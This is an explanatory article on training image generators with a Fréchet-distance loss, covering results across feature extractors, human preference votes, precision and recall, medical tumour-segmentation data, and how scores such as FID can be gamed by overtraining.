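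The summary score is the average FDr over six extractors: Inception, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and SigLIP. The extractors contribute unequally to this average. CLIP and SigLIP, which both learned from images and their captions, account for two thirds of pMF-B's starting score of 13.70, while Inception accounts for about 2%.

Each row of the next table shows a copy of pMF-B trained on different features. To train on several extractors at once, Yang and colleagues divide each FD by its own current value, treated as a constant, so that no extractor dominates just because its FD is large.

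| Features used for training | FID | FDr, ConvNeXt | FDr, DINOv2 | FDr, MAE | FDr, SigLIP | FDr, CLIP | Six-extractor average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released generator) | 3.31 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 0.34 | 4.93 | 7.48 | 17.38 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
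| MAE | 6.42 | 1.92 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 0.85 | 4.65 | 2.36 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |
| Real validation images | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training on Inception features cuts the FID by three quarters but the mean FDr over the six feature extractors by only a fifth. Training on SigLIP features cuts that mean by more than half, although it more than doubles the FID. Some of the drop in the mean comes from SigLIP being one of the six, but the mean FDr of the other five also falls, from 10.2 to 6.3.

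Training on either Inception or ConvNeXt features lowers the Fréchet distance measured with both, whereas training on DINOv2 or SigLIP features raises both distances. The Inception and ConvNeXt distances probably move together because this ConvNeXt, like Inception, finished its training on ImageNet labels.

Yang and colleagues also judged from samples that the versions trained on newer features generated objects with better structure than the Inception version did, even though those versions had higher FIDs.

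The gap between the two scores is wider for JiT, a diffusion model that normally needs 50 steps. Run in a single step, JiT-L produces very poor images, with an FID of 291.59. Training it on Inception features lowers the FID to 0.77, better than the 50-step version's 2.59, but its six-extractor average is 12.86, worse than the 50-step version's 10.73. Training on features from all three extractors gives an FID of 0.85 and an average of 3.29.

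The same method turned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, into a one-step generator. Its pictures took on the look of the reference set. They were photographic after training against 3 million web images and stylised after training against 60,000 images made with GPT-4o.

### Better than real images on FID, but not to people

The validation images have an FID of 1.68, higher than that of many generators that never trained on the FD, such as RAE-XL (1.16) and BAR-L (1.01). Yet these two generators have six-extractor averages of 3.26 and 3.57, far worse than the real images' score of 1.

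The FID measures closeness to the training set's mean and covariance, so a generator's score below 1.68 doesn't mean that its images are more realistic than photographs. The validation set differs from the training set in these statistics partly by chance and perhaps partly because its content differs. Vashist and colleagues got 0.76 for a class-balanced set of 50,000 real photographs, so real images can also score below 1.68.

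Yang and colleagues checked the scores against human judgement. Seventeen people compared pairs of anonymous 3 × 3 grids, each showing nine images of the same ImageNet class. They chose the grid with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie, which counted as half a vote for each side. The study collected 2,929 valid votes in two kinds of comparison:

- **Before and after training.** For one generator from each of three families, people saw images made from the same noise by the released version and by the version trained on three extractors. They preferred the trained version in all three families.
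- **Generated and real.** People compared three generators with validation photographs. The trained version of pMF-H, the largest model in the pMF family, did best, but people still preferred the photographs.

That version of pMF-H has an FID of 0.77, less than half the photographs' score. Its FDr averaged over six extractors is 1.89, which is above 1 and so correctly ranks it behind real images. The average hides large differences between extractors, since pMF-H also beats real images on ConvNeXt and MAE features but has an FDr of 5.77 on CLIP features.

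Every trained generator in the study used three extractors. The votes therefore show that training on the FD can improve images, but they don't test the claim that a version trained only on Inception looks worse than its FID suggests.

### Recall bias, seen through training

Training a generator on the FD shows in which direction the FD pushes it, rather than just which finished generator the FD favours. Yang and colleagues trained each of nine generators once on Inception features and once on the three extractors together, then measured precision and recall. In all 18 cases, the generator had lower precision and higher recall after this training than the released version. For the JiT models, the released version uses many steps.

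| Generator | Released: precision, recall | Trained on Inception: precision, recall | Trained on three extractors: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-B | 0.81, 0.52 | 0.76, 0.67 | 0.77, 0.64 |
| pMF-H | 0.80, 0.59 | 0.76, 0.68 | 0.77, 0.68 |
| JiT-B | 0.81, 0.50 | 0.76, 0.67 | 0.78, 0.60 |
| iMF-XL | 0.78, 0.63 | 0.76, 0.68 | 0.77, 0.67 |
| Real validation images | 0.75, 0.66 | – | – |

Training on three extractors lowered pMF-H's precision by 0.03 and raised its recall by 0.09, as one would expect if the Fréchet distance is biased toward recall.

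The precision and recall of real photographs suggest another reading. The released pMF-H had higher precision and lower recall than real photographs, as one would expect from a generator with guidance built in. An unbiased loss would therefore also lower precision and raise recall, because it would add the missing variety until both matched the values for real photographs.

The final precision and recall fit a correction better than a simple preference for recall. After training on Inception features, all nine generators had a precision of 0.75 or 0.76 and a recall between 0.67 and 0.69, although their recall had started between 0.50 and 0.63. A simple preference for recall would not explain why precision settled so close to the real value. People also preferred the trained images, so the lower precision doesn't seem to reflect a visible loss of quality. The remaining evidence for a preference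 for recall is that recall exceeded the real value by 0.01 to 0.03 in all nine cases. Even that could be an artefact, since widely scattered generated images enlarge the balls that nearest-neighbour recall uses.

A better test would start from a generator with too much variety and too little precision. In *Beyond Token-Level Cross-Entropy*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied FD-loss to eight generators that build an image from discrete codes, which cut the FID by 41.4% on average. Recall rose in six and precision fell in six, but all eight had started with more precision and less recall than real photographs, so none of them provides that test.

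Their shorter experiments do show that the extractor affects the balance between precision and recall. LlamaGen, one of these generators, started with a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.45. After 3,000 steps on Inception features alone, recall was 0.53. After 3,000 steps on Inception, MAE and SigLIP together, precision was 0.85 and recall was still 0.45. In the nine generators of Yang and colleagues, training on Inception alone also never gave higher precision or lower recall than training on the three extractors. This agrees with the two-mode example, in which how far apart the extractor placed the modes determined which model had the lower FD.

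### Training data for tumour detection

Generated medical images can be tested in a way that doesn't depend on how they look. In *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss*, Marshall, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models to generate scans that match given outlines of organs and tumours, then continued training with FD-loss. They used a queue of 5,000 images and passed gradients through 16 images at a time, over all 25 denoising steps.

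The researchers then used the generated scans as extra training data for a network that marks tumours in real scans. The Dice score measures how well the network's marks overlap with the true outlines, where 100 per cent is a perfect match. "Altered copies" are real scans that the researchers rotated, flipped, deformed, or made brighter or darker.

| Test data | Real scans only | With altered copies | With generated scans | With generated scans after FD-loss |
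|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver CT, LiTS, tumours | 14.5 | 44.9 | 46.9 | 52.3 |
| Liver CT, MCT-LTDiag, tumours | 45.9 | 60.8 | 60.9 | 64.5 |
| Brain MRI, enhancing tumour | 61.4 | 68.2 | 65.0 | 66.9 |
| Brain MRI, dead tumour core | 36.3 | 47.6 | 46.4 | 47.4 |

FD-loss made the generated scans more useful in every row. On brain scans, the altered copies still gave slightly higher Dice scores, but the marked boundaries were closer to the true ones with FD-loss. The last column uses the best of four extractors for each dataset, chosen on the same test scans, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

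The choice of extractor decided whether FD-loss helped at all:

| Features used for FD-loss | LiTS, tumours | MCT-LTDiag, tumours | Brain MRI, enhancing tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 60.9 | 65.0 |
| Inception trained on ImageNet | 44.5 | 55.8 | 65.3 |
| Inception trained on RadImageNet | 47.2 | 52.4 | 63.3 |
| BiomedCLIP, trained on biomedical images and text | 47.7 | 62.9 | 66.9 |
| DINO-type network trained on CT (liver) or MRI (brain) | 52.3 | 64.5 | 65.5 |

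Inception features made the generated liver scans less useful than without FD-loss. The version trained on RadImageNet did worst on two of the three datasets, which fits the poor agreement with specialists that Woodland and colleagues found for the same kind of extractor. Using an extractor trained on the same type of scan helped on the liver but wasn't decisive on the brain, where BiomedCLIP did better than a network trained on 50,000 brain MRI volumes.

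Marshall and colleagues also tested the formula's two terms separately on LiTS. With only the mean term, the tumour score was 27.3, compared with 46.9 without FD-loss. The mean term pushes every image's features in the same direction, so it does not help preserve the variety of tumours. The covariance term alone gave 41.7, and the two terms together gave 52.3.

Other groups have since adapted the method to speech synthesis and image restoration. *Fréchet Distance Loss on Speech Representations for Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses it alongside the usual speech objectives. *An Efficient Training Paradigm for Image Restoration via Improved Fréchet Loss* (2026) replaces the fixed statistics of a whole dataset with statistics from current and recent pairs of restored and high-quality images.

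### What a score measures after training on it

Training a generator on the FID pushes it to match the mean and covariance of real images' Inception features, whatever else it gets wrong. The FID still measures how closely these statistics match, but it becomes much weaker evidence about anything else.

Yang and colleagues deliberately overtrained pMF-B on Inception-based scores, at 100 times the normal learning rate, to show that these scores can improve while the images get worse. The FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09, and the Inception score reached 660, compared with 232 for real images. The pictures had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours, and the six-extractor average rose to 50.66.

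Such failures don't require an extreme learning rate. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, call the problem "Fréchet hacking". They left pMF-B unchanged and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its images. The noise was clearly visible, yet it improved the FID from 3.31 to 2.56. In a normal training run of JiT-B on Inception features, the FDr on Inception fell by 29.4% between steps 50,000 and 75,000, while the FDr on CLIP, which was not used in training, rose by 8.5%.

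An FID of zero would not determine the generated distribution, because FID depends only on the mean and covariance of the features. Berthet and colleagues show how to match any mean and covariance with two points per feature direction, one on each side of the mean, in suitable proportions. For Inception's 2,048 features, that is 4,096 points. A generator that produced only 4,096 different images could therefore have a true FID of zero, if images with the required features exist.

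Scores on extractors not used in training are a better check. For pMF-H, training on SigLIP, Inception and MAE lowered the average FDr on the other three from 6.09 to 2.69, so most of the improvement carried over. The two sets of extractors aren't fully independent, though, because ConvNeXt was trained similarly to Inception, and CLIP similarly to SigLIP.

A better single extractor doesn't remove the problem. In *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on DINOv2 features alone, using a kernel distance. They evaluated it with a Wasserstein distance between features projected onto random lines, scaled like FDr so that real images score 1. On DINOv2 features, the score fell from 1.81 to 1.01. A generated lizard became hard to tell from a photograph, but a generated typewriter still had an implausible arrangement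 of keys.

One remedy is to train an extractor alongside the generator. Gao and colleagues keep the three fixed extractors and add a fourth, which learns to maximize the FD between real and generated images while the generator learns to reduce it. Because the fourth extractor could increase the FD just by scaling up its features, the method rescales them so that the features of real images always have roughly unit variance in every direction. Adding this extractor to FD-loss lowered JiT-L's average FDr on three unused extractors from 5.46 to 3.20. Without the rescaling, JiT-B's FID rose to 10.69.

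Feng and colleagues instead train on ten extractors, giving more weight to those on which the generated images are still furthest from real ones. They also replace the FD with a kernel distance and draw 5,120 fresh images at every step, because stale statistics bias the gradient. In a short comparison on DINOv2 features, kernel distances worked better as losses than the FD. Applied to the trained pMF-H, the full method, iRDM, lowered the generator's average scaled distance over 14 extractors from 2.05 to 1.30. On the four extractors not used in training, the improvement was smaller, from 1.98 to 1.54.

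PickScore, a network that predicts human preferences, scored iRDM's images higher than real photographs in 63.6% of comparisons. That result needs confirmation from human voters, who had preferred real photographs to images from the generator that iRDM started from.
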